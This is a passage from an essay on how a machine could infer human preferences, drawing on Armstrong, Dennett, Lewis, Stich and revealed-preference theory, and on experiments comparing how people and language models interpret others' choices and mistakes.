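In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong describes the shared assumptions as a stance that people take towards one another, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) explains the idea with Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer, whose next move can be predicted in three ways. From the physical stance, one traces what happens in its circuits. From the design stance, one works through its program. From the intentional stance, one asks what a good move would be, given the information the computer has, and expects it to make that move.

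Armstrong's preference stance also treats something as having preferences, but allows that it may pursue them badly. Dennett wanted to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to find out what people prefer so that a machine can satisfy those preferences. An explanation can predict behaviour without being useful for Armstrong's purpose. For example, the indifferent explanation of Anna, on which she wants nothing and just takes the bus, predicts every journey but doesn't help anyone who wants to help her.

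In everyday life the two purposes seem to coincide, because people predict one another better when they assume particular wants and weaknesses. Armstrong attributes this to an "empathy machine", an evolved ability to model other people as human. Anyone who has walked past a bakery while hungry can guess what Clara will do at the shop door without a theory of discounting. Armstrong suggests that this ability reuses people's own goals and their understanding of their own rationality because that was easier to evolve than a separate process for prediction.

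When people applied the same ability to the weather, they came up with gods. "Thor is angry" sounds simpler than electromagnetism because the listener already has a working model of anger. Suppose a program for human emotions takes a million symbols, the laws of electromagnetism take a thousand, and attributing the anger to Thor takes twenty. The Thor explanation then takes twenty symbols for a person, who already has the program, but 1,000,020 for a machine that lacks it, so electromagnetism is simpler for the machine. The usual explanation of Clara's donuts also depends on the million-symbol program, so the assumption that she is fully rational may be simpler for a machine without it.

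This helps explain why Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusions about simplicity seem odd at first. They excluded programming languages tailored to make the sensible account of a person short. A human brain works somewhat like one of those languages, so the sensible account of Anna seems simplest to other people.

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts doubted that the human way of separating aims from methods would be so unnatural for a machine. The commenter's example was hockey, where teams switch sides at the start of the second period. An observer who has described each team's aim separately from its way of playing can then swap the aims instead of describing the play all over again. If people find it useful to treat preferences separately, the commenter argued, a machine probably will too. Armstrong thought that the division that saves the most space would probably not be the one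 that best isolates preferences, but he granted that it might be and that this should be tested empirically. The commenter seems right that some division between aims and methods makes the overall description shorter. Hockey is a favourable case, though, because its rules state what the teams are trying to do.

### What the parts of Alice's algorithm mean

If behaviour and simplicity are not enough, a machine might look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong explores this with the poker game in which Alice may want Bob's money or Bob himself. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* gives a version in which she holds four tens, which only a straight flush would beat, and must call or fold against a confident Bob. Asking Alice what she wants may not help, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker and romance. Her earlier play may not help either, since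 she could have played hard to make Bob's final victory sweeter.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* turns her decision into a short program, which first calculates

P_win = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

h₁ is her chance of winning judging by the cards, if Bob's hand is random, and h₂ is her chance judging by Bob's behaviour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much she relies on the cards. An Alice who wants the money calls if P_win is above 0.55 and otherwise folds, while an Alice who wants to lose calls if P_win is below 0.55 and otherwise folds. Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.20.

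| Weight on the cards (a) | Calls if P_win is | P_win | Action | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.55 | 0.99 | Calls | Wants the money and expects to have the better hand |
| 0 | above 0.55 | 0.20 | Folds | Wants the money and expects to have the worse hand |
| 1 | below 0.55 | 0.99 | Folds | Wants Bob and expects to have the better hand |
| 0 | below 0.55 | 0.20 | Calls | Wants Bob and expects to have the worse hand |

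Each action is consistent with both wants, but someone who can read the program can tell the four Alices apart. The no-free-lunch result does not rule this out, because it applies to observers who see only behaviour.

Anyone reading the program still has to trust its labels. The meaning of h₁ is in little doubt, because it rises as Alice's cards improve. But we know for certain only that h₂ responds to how confident Bob seems. Perhaps Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, and a low h₂ represents her belief that his hand is weak. The Alice in the second row would then be folding a hand she expects to win, which suggests that she wants Bob. This reinterprets h₂ without changing how the program runs.

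h₂ looks much more like an estimate of Alice's chances if it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or if it also rises when Alice's own cards are better. An observer who accepts this evidence assumes that if seeing the cards corrects a quantity, that quantity is a belief about the cards. This assumption is reasonable, but it works less well for people who learn badly.

In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "Aquatic", and Alice has to guess which of four words he means: Dolphin, New York, Comet or Lice. Her program picks the word closest to the clue on its map of Bob's associations, and it picks New York, which is on the coast. After each round it updates the map and makes it worse. Alice may be trying to win with a terrible map, or trying to lose with a good map of what Bob does not mean. Armstrong would lean towards the first explanation if the map were part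 of a larger model that Alice used whenever she saw or thought about Bob.

Since brains have no labels, Armstrong proposes looking for the judgments people make in their mental models of situations, such as marking some outcomes as better than others. He treats these judgments as the raw material of preferences. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* gives examples, including "I want chocolate now" and "I'm irrational around them", and mentions regret as one way to detect them. People often share these judgments. Most think, for example, that drinking alcohol makes someone less rational.

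A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post about a "non-human Alice", pointed out that when Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a small model of Bob, with its own labels for better and worse. A machine that mistook those labels for Alice's own would give her what she thinks Bob wants. To avoid this, the machine needs assumptions about which models and labels are hers, and the commenter thought cognitive science was a long way from supplying them.

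### Rational agents, or people like ourselves

Philosophers worked on a similar problem decades earlier. In "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history, the charge of every particle in him, and which physical events depend on which others. The observer has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis's observer has far more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's, but Lewis still thought the observer needed principles to get from the physical facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings.

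Stalnaker writes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Donald Davidson. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that anyone interpreting an unknown language must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time, because what people say depends on both. He compared this with decision theory, in which a choice depends on how likely people think an outcome is and how much they want it. Behavior depends on both the planner and the reward function in the same way.

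Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which interpreters take speakers to be mostly right by the interpreters' own standards. If Anna says that the bus is faster than walking, charity is a reason to look for a sense in which that's true, perhaps that it is faster in snow. In 1973, Richard Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, by which interpreters assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other, and with the world, in much the way the interpreters' own are. If Anna has only seen an old timetable, an interpreter with the same timetable would have made the same mistake, so the interpreter can take her to mean what she said and conclude that she is wrong.

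McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, made a different objection to charity. He argued that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, it would have the absurd consequence that people could never even raise sceptical worries about whether there is an external world or whether other people have minds.

Lewis used a principle of charity close to Grandy's, under which we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting what we would believe and want in his place. He added a principle of rationalisation, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational in the sense of decision theory. Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

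Dennett assumed even more rationality. Stich reports that an intentional system, in Dennett's sense, believes what it ought to believe given its senses and history, wants what it ought to want given its biological needs, and does what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

In its usual form, the noisy-rational model includes Dennett's assumptions about belief and action but allows for random mistakes. The person knows what each action leads to and tends to choose the best one. But the model has no counterpart to Dennett's assumption about desires, or to Lewis's requirement that Karl should want what we would want in his place. It can therefore arrive at the log-policy reward, under which how much Ben wants each dessert is determined entirely by how often he takes it. Researchers who limit the reward function to a few sensible features are in effect adding back a charitable assumption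 about desires.

Stich thinks that Dennett's assumptions misdescribe how people understand one another. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him 2 cents too little in change, Stich first thinks that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Under the noisy-rational model, a boy who made this mistake on most sales would count as preferring to give the wrong change.

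Dennett considered allowing for imperfect rationality, but worried that fixing a permitted level of error would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than k illegal moves counts as legal. A fixed β is much like such a rule. It sets how much irrationality the observer expects, but not whether that irrationality comes from bad arithmetic, temptation or an old timetable.

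Stich writes that "we measure others not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". He builds on the philosopher W. V. Quine's observation that we attribute a belief to someone by imagining ourselves in that person's state of mind and saying what would then come naturally to us. So the kind of mistake matters. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied the danger, but nobody had yet proved the theorem needed to show this, so he has an excuse. Otto, a junior employee, has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He sees the light and does nothing. If he says that it just never occurred to him to give the order, people will not accept this and will look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew, but most people can imagine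 making only Oscar's mistake.

Evans and colleagues' model of temptation and false belief is closer to Stich's account than the noisy-rational model is, because it includes familiar ways of going wrong. A machine that fully copied how people judge one another would also copy the limits of those judgments. Many people can't imagine making the mistake of going back ten times to check that the stove is off, so they may decide that someone who does this likes checking. Stich accepts that very unusual minds fall outside this kind of explanation. A programmer's folk psychology is therefore likely to work worst for users least like the programmer.

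### What agreement can justify

Suppose ten people all judge that Clara's donuts are a mistake, and that each of them is right about such things 80% of the time. If they judge independently, starting from even odds, their agreement makes the odds that they are right 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If they agree only because evolution gave them all the same way of judging, ten judgments are no more evidence than one, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Armstrong's explanation of why people agree is closer to the second case. Nor can anyone check the 80% figure without an independent way of finding out what Clara wants.

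People who shared an empathy machine could agree that Thor caused lightning and still be wrong. A better theory of lightning eventually corrected them, but there may be no such theory for people's wants and mistakes.

Armstrong avoids this problem by not treating agreement as evidence. In his view, the shared assumptions "form part of a definition of human values". A machine can't learn human values directly, because they don't exist in the world until somebody defines them, but it can learn what people take one another's values to be. He also sees a practical advantage in this approach, because learning what Anna wants gives a machine information only about Anna, while learning how people interpret one another lets it interpret anyone.

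Armstrong's commenter objected that people's assumptions about one another are hidden in the same brains as their wants, so they should be just as hard to extract. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier, but did not think the task was hopeless. The commenter also objected that a shared judgment can be wrong. If people think Clara values one thing, but would decide after long reflection and with better information that she values another, a machine should not act on what they think now. Armstrong said he shared this fear, which was why he wanted to include people's preferences about their own preferences.

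The second objection is more serious. Once the standard is what people would conclude on reflection, their agreement today is only evidence of that conclusion. Armstrong then needs a reason to think the evidence is good, and ten people who share a blind spot again provide no more evidence than one.

A realist would reply that wants are facts about people, and that shared judgment is useful because it detects those facts. A commenter called Veedrac, whose remarks prompted Armstrong to write about the preference stance, defended a version of this view. Perhaps people avoid misery because it is bad, rather than it being bad because they avoid it. There would then be a physical difference between someone who competently seeks good experiences and someone who incompetently seeks bad ones, even though swapping the signs in a description adds almost no complexity. Veedrac compared this to a landscape.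 A program that searches a map for low ground is about as complex as one that searches an inverted map for high ground, but going down an actual mountain can be much simpler than climbing the mountain's inverse.

Veedrac was less of a realist about reward functions. Suppose one chess program picks the move with the highest score, and another reverses every score and picks the lowest. If the second runs on a computer that also stores plus and minus signs the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals in both machines. Veedrac concluded that the difference between rational and anti-rational play exists only in the description, and that the real facts are about experience. Armstrong answered that empathy makes one interpretation of a person feel like a fact.

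The realist is more convincing about the sign. It is hard to believe that Anna's toothache is bad for her only because other people have taken a certain stance. But Clara's pleasure in the donuts and her regret afterwards are both real, and how each feels does not determine which should guide a machine.

Lewis later gave the realist more help. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he said he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If a certain brain state leads most people to look for food, that is a reason to call it hunger in Karl, even if Karl behaves strangely. Comparing Karl with other people could therefore expose mistakes peculiar to him, but not those nearly everyone makes, such as putting off tedious work.

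Realists also need a reason to think that shared judgment is accurate. Evolution does not guarantee this because, as Stich points out against Dennett, natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may do very well. Similarly, people who see every accident as a deliberate insult might be safer. The best evidence of accuracy is that people predict one another fairly well, but correctly predicting both Clara's visit and her regret does not show which of the two is the mistake.

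People's agreement on an assumption seems to be a practical reason for using it more than a theoretical one. A machine has to use somebody's assumptions, and readers have less reason to complain about a clickbait filter that uses assumptions they share. This defence depends on readers agreeing, which researchers can measure, and it does not justify the filter to a reader who likes gossip.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

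Many economists would rather not make claims about what goes on in people's minds. They use "prefers coffee to tea" to mean "chooses coffee over tea". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this usage, even for people who want everyday explanations of behaviour.

A woman usually has coffee in the morning but drinks tea before an important meeting. Her flatmate would explain that she likes the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down. If the options in a formal model were just "coffee" and "tea", her choices would look inconsistent, so the model needs options such as "tea, before an important meeting, when not running late, with enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to anything so detailed. On an ordinary morning the woman is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. If preferences are mental states, the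 model includes states that she probably doesn't have. If they are patterns of choice, the model describes her correctly, but it can also describe habits, impulses and the behaviour of pigeons.

On this reading, the noisy-rational model summarizes what people choose, so the objection that it treats Clara's temptation as a want does not apply. She picks the café when she is at home and the donuts when she is at the shop door, and her choices are consistent when the options are described in that much detail. The model is then a sound way to forecast the shop's donut sales.

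Thoma argues that preferences in the mental sense differ from choices only when people act against their preferences, and that in those cases the preferences would not explain the choice anyway. She is right about explanation, but a machine that is supposed to give Clara what she wants needs to know her preferences in exactly those cases.

Thoma thinks observers can infer ordinary wants from patterns of choice, as when someone notices that she switches to tea before meetings and concludes that she wants to stay calm. Her example of a child swapping cards with pictures of mythical creatures shows how much the inference depends on what the observer already knows. If the child explains that she preferred the new card, an adult learns nothing. The card may be prettier, complete a set or win a later game, and an adult who doesn't know what children do with such cards can't easily tell which. Armstrong's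 chocolate bidder also follows a clear pattern, offering a euro more after hearing a high number, yet hardly anyone would infer a desire to pay more after high numbers. Observers infer the wish to stay calm but not the wish to pay more because they can imagine having only the first.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the behavioural reading because a preference that is just a pattern of choice can't cause the choice. He also argues that economists can have the generality Thoma values without giving up mental states if they define those states by their function and leave open how the brain or any other system performs it.

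Beck's other main argument concerns beliefs. Sam mistakes wasabi paste for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. The choice alone suggests that Sam prefers a spoonful of wasabi, which would lead to bad predictions about Sam's next meal. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) answers objections of this type by arguing that economists should describe the options in a way that takes account of the person's beliefs, while still treating the preference as a choice. On that description, Sam chose avocado, and Anna, if she has the old timetable, chose what she thought was the faster journey. But the spoonful is equally good evidence that Sam loves wasabi. An observer who saw nothing else would conclude that Sam had made a mistake only by assuming that hardly anybody wants to eat wasabi by the spoonful.

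## Experiments on how people and language models read others' mistakes

An observer who calls Sam's spoonful of wasabi a mistake is assuming something about what people want, and psychologists have tried to measure such assumptions. They show people a film of a figure acting, ask what the figure is after, and look for a mathematical model that reproduces the answers. If the noisy-rational model did, a researcher could defend fixing it in advance as a summary of how people already understand one another. But people in different places could understand one another differently. Even if everyone used the same model, they could still predict one another badly, or predict well without knowing what would be good for the person they are watching.

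### A dot in a maze

For *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. They told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal. When the animation paused, the participants rated how likely each goal was.

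Baker and colleagues then compared the ratings with several models. In all of them, each step carries a small penalty until the alien reaches its goal, and the alien chooses its steps by the Boltzmann formula. The models differ in what an alien can want. The paper introduces the differences with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards one fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. A cruder model considers only the last step and assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

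In a second task, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four paths and judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Errand on the way | Last step only |
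|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the present goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The model with one fixed goal and random slips had the lowest correlation with people's judgements in every task, although the errand model did no better in the second task. Its weakness shows on paths where the alien walks round the wall when it could have gone through the gap, which suggests that it is heading for A, and then turns towards B. People switched their guess to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

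Suppose the first ten steps make A 20 times as likely as B, and the eleventh is 10 times as probable for an alien heading for B as for one heading for A. If the goal can't change, A is still ahead by 2 to 1. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the alien drops its goal before the eleventh step and picks A or B at random. The odds for A then fall to about 5 to 1 before the step, and after the step B leads by about 2 to 1.

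Under the fixed-goal model, detours could only be noise, so the model fitted the first task best with a β of 0.5. At that value, an alien takes a step that lengthens its route by 2 about 37% as often as the best step. The model with changing goals fitted best with a β of 2, which reduces this to about 2% as often.

These results partly support the noisy-rational model as a summary of folk psychology. All the best models include the Boltzmann formula, so people seem to expect others to act efficiently with occasional lapses. But when an alien strayed far, people tended to revise their view of what it wanted rather than attribute the detour to noise. They had little reason to do otherwise, since the instructions described intelligent aliens with goals, and the films were not designed to show forgetfulness or temptation.

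Baker and colleagues also point out that enough errands can explain any path, which is the problem of degenerate explanations again. Their model avoids this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so it infers an errand only if the detour is large or the alien keeps passing through the same place. Their example is a person who regularly walks a few blocks out of the way when going home, probably to buy groceries.

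By that rule, Clara means to visit the donut shop, and the noisy-rational model leads to the same conclusion. Some of Evans and colleagues' human judges suggested that temptation explained a similar walk, but they knew that the walker had passed a donut shop. Much of folk psychology seems to be this kind of knowledge about donuts, deadlines and relatives, and people can't use it when they are shown an unlabelled maze.

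### The gem behind the locked door

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) deliberately put mistakes into the films in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. In one puzzle, a figure tries to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one film, the figure uses a key on the first door to the red gem without first fetching the two other keys within reach, and gets stuck at the second door.

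Viewers named the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the figure would never reach it. At that moment, the noisy-rational model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key. The model assumes that people foresee all the consequences of every move. Wasting the key is one of the worst moves for someone who wants the red gem, so the model treats it as strong evidence that the figure wants something else.

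In Alanqary and colleagues' model, people think a few moves ahead, act, and then think again. How far ahead they think varies at random. They can also confuse their goal with a similar one or make a mistake while carrying out a good plan.

This model can distinguish a failed plan from a slip by how long the mistake lasts. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, the step may have been an accident. If they turn back at the bus stop, they probably forgot the keys. A long run of wrong steps, like Clara's ten lunches, is unlikely if each is an independent slip, but a single lapse of planning explains the whole walk. A model that allows only for slips would imply that the person had wanted to go to the bus stop.

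In a second puzzle, the figure stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, which the viewers have seen in advance. In one case, the figure wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". Viewers recognised the word despite the wrong order, while the noisy-rational model rated words such as "reap" more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the films, the full model's correlation with the viewers was 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 viewers) and 0.86 in the word puzzle (27 viewers). The noisy-rational model did slightly better than the full model on simple slips in the gem puzzle. It also did well on bad plans in the word puzzle, which Alanqary and colleagues attribute to the figure losing only one or two moves before it recovered. Random noise seems to be an adequate stand-in for mistakes only when people correct them quickly.

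More noise would not fix this. In the gem puzzle, the noisy-rational model fitted best with β at 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. At that value, a move that wastes eight steps is still 37% as likely as the best move, so ordinary moves give only weak evidence.

Viewers could agree about these mistakes partly because they knew the possible goals, and "paer" was not on the list of words. If a figure could want to build "paer" for its own sake, the same film would show it succeeding. As in the simulations, the researchers chose each figure's goal, and they paid each viewer according to the probability the viewer assigned to that goal. The experiment therefore shows only that viewers understood the films as the researchers intended.

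After each of their last two films, viewers also said whether they had seen a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word puzzle, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. People can apparently allow for a mistake without being able to name it. A machine that learned only from their answers about whether they saw a mistake would therefore miss part of what they use to work out a goal.

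### American and Indian explanations

Baker and colleagues recruited from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alanqary and colleagues recruited online in the United States, so these experiments measured folk psychology in one country. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard reviews ethnographic and experimental reports to ask whether parts of the European-American understanding of the mind are universal, and discusses much cultural variation.

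The psychologist Joan Miller published the best-known comparison in 1984. According to Macmillan's *Culture*, part of a psychology textbook, she asked participants to explain everyday actions. This was a familiar test for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Miller measured the share of explanations that mentioned the person's personality or attitudes, counting only those that mentioned either the person or the situation. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, that share was higher among Americans than among Hindus in India, and the gap was wider for adults than for children, which suggests that people pick up the habit as they grow up. The National Academies' *Cultural Variations in Cognition* lists India, China and Japan as places where researchers did not find the error.

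Miller's result is evidence that people disagree about why others act, which is not quite the same as disagreeing about which acts are mistakes. "Clara has no willpower" and "Clara loves donuts" both refer to her character, but only the first implies that she errs. "The shop is right on her way" refers to her situation, and it could describe either a temptation or a convenience. An American and an Indian observer could therefore explain her lunches differently and still agree on whether she should have walked past the shop.

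The two explanations would probably lead to different predictions, though. If Clara lacks willpower, she will give in to other treats on other streets, but if her route is the problem, she will be fine once she changes it. A machine might therefore offer her training in self-control under the first explanation and a map under the second.

### Assuming that other people are rational

Observers can agree about what someone will do next and all be wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2017 experiment in which Jern and colleagues tested how people infer likings from single choices. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of candies and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Taking that candy instead of two others is good evidence of liking it, but taking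 it when nothing else is on offer is no evidence. Rankings calculated from the noisy-rational model had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings. When electric shocks replaced the candies, so that the chooser was picking the least bad option, the highest correlation was 0.93.

This is the strongest result here in favour of the fixed assumption as an account of folk psychology. But each choice was presented alone, without a plan beforehand or regret afterwards, so participants who suspected a systematic mistake had no evidence to judge by.

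People's own choices are less orderly. Liu and colleagues used data on real choices between gambles, covering 9,831 problems that at least 15 people each had answered. The share of people who chose a gamble correlated only 0.48 with whether it had the higher average payoff. Random slips would lower that correlation, but so would regular patterns that psychologists have found. People tend to take long shots at a gain but avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely, and they do the reverse with losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that a model with four adjustable numbers, based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predicts people's risky choices with a correlation above 0.75. In prospect theory, people can distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

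People seem to underestimate these patterns in others. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. This can lead observers to misread a choice. Suppose Ben takes $50 for certain over a coin toss for $110, which is worth $55 on average. An observer who expects him to choose the option with the higher average will look for a special reason, such as a moral objection to gambling, when Ben only dislikes risk as most people do.

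Language models are an obvious place to look for folk psychology because they learn from a lot of writing in which people explain one another. Liu and colleagues tested five models current in spring 2024. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the higher average payoff but only 0.61 with what people chose. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people chose. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

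The same models were much better at matching how human observers interpret other people's choices. Liu and colleagues gave them Jern's 47 choices two at a time and built a ranking from the answers. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for the candies and 0.87 for the shocks. It had apparently learned how people interpret one another, including their tendency to assume too much rationality. We don't know whether it assumed more rationality than people do, because nobody had asked people to predict the same gambles.

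### Newer language models

Tests from 2026 gave more mixed results. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people chatted with a program and then made a decision. The decisions were designed to show either framing effects, in which the wording of an option changes how attractive it is, or status quo bias, a pull towards whatever is already in place. Before deciding, some participants answered easy questions about their tastes, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performers whose fees and ratings depended on one another, and remember the details. The harder conversation strengthened some of the biases.

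The researchers then gave language models each person's demographic details and conversation and asked them to predict that person's decision. Accuracy varied by problem, but the predictions reproduced both biases and the way a demanding conversation strengthened them. So we can no longer say in general that language models expect people to be rational. However, both biases are famous and textbooks describe them at length, and a model may do worse with an unnamed bias.

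More capable models did not always predict people better. Models in the GPT-4 family matched people more closely than the newer GPT-5 did. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering make more rational choices themselves than models which don't. If a model predicts people partly by working out what it would choose, better reasoning could make its predictions less accurate. That would fit Liu and colleagues' results, in which step-by-step reasoning moved predictions closer to the option with the highest average payoff, but neither paper tests this explanation.

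Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, examined how language models choose for themselves. They offered 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some descriptions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product when it was described as a treat, much as people are. The study tested the theory that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. If Stich is right that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, a language model that used the same method to predict people's choices could be right about familiar purchases for the wrong reasons, and then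 be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

Developers already use language models to stand in for customers when they test other AI systems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages when it played a customer, compared with 15% for real customers. The simulated customers also volunteered information and tolerated errors, so the systems under test succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with them, compared with 63.6% with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with Americans because earlier work had found a Western, English-speaking bias in language models, so the match should be closest there. Even so, the simulations made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were for real users and the hardest tasks look harder. A machine that took its folk psychology from such models would see people as unusually patient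 and probably as more American than they are.

Models can also infer a preference where there is none. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They also told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. People with no preference between the currencies would make the same choices, because they would be getting more money. The choices show only that a Tana is not worth more than about 1.08 Tenits to them. Yet when the models later chose between a lottery and a fixed sum, they favoured the fixed sum more if it was in the currency that people had supposedly preferred. Neither model is recent, but the error is important for value learning because the models treated a choice as evidence of a want without accounting for what else would have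 produced it.

### Predicting a choice and advising on it

Someone who sees the figure use its only key on the wrong door can help by bringing another key, because the goal is settled and only the plan is bad. In one of Pilli and Nallur's problems, participants chose a restaurant, and the program gave the distance in either miles or minutes. Suppose 60% choose the better but more distant restaurant when they see miles, and 45% when they see minutes. A model could predict both figures exactly, and every observer could agree on them, without anyone knowing whether the choices made with miles or those made with minutes reflect what people want. Without that knowledge, a machine's recommendation would depend on the units it happens to use.

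Pilli and Nallur hope such predictions will let a program step in when a user is likely to be biased and encourage a more rational decision. This is sensible if the user has misunderstood the distance. But if seeing the distance in minutes reminds people how much they dislike driving, the program would discourage a choice they have good reason to make.

Liu and colleagues suggest two separate training aims: models that simulate people should match how people behave, and models that work with people should match how people expect others to behave. A model trained for the first aim would predict that Clara buys donuts, while one trained for the second might predict that she reaches the café, as she planned. A developer who wants a machine to help Clara needs a third aim, which is to find out which lunch is better for her.

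Language models may copy a pattern of human behaviour even when it is described to them as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models the abstracts of research papers that estimate how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. One paper's estimate is 1.96 and another's is 1.07. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 is worth 50 cents on average. To someone who weighs losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, it is worth −$1.90, and at 1.07 it is worth about 33 cents. The models then decided whether to accept tosses like this one. The more loss aversion an abstract reported, the more the models showed, although the research described it as a bias. Their instructions were to use only the information in the abstract, which makes the copying less surprising. But an adviser that worked this way would tell people to refuse a good bet because other people had mistakenly refused it.
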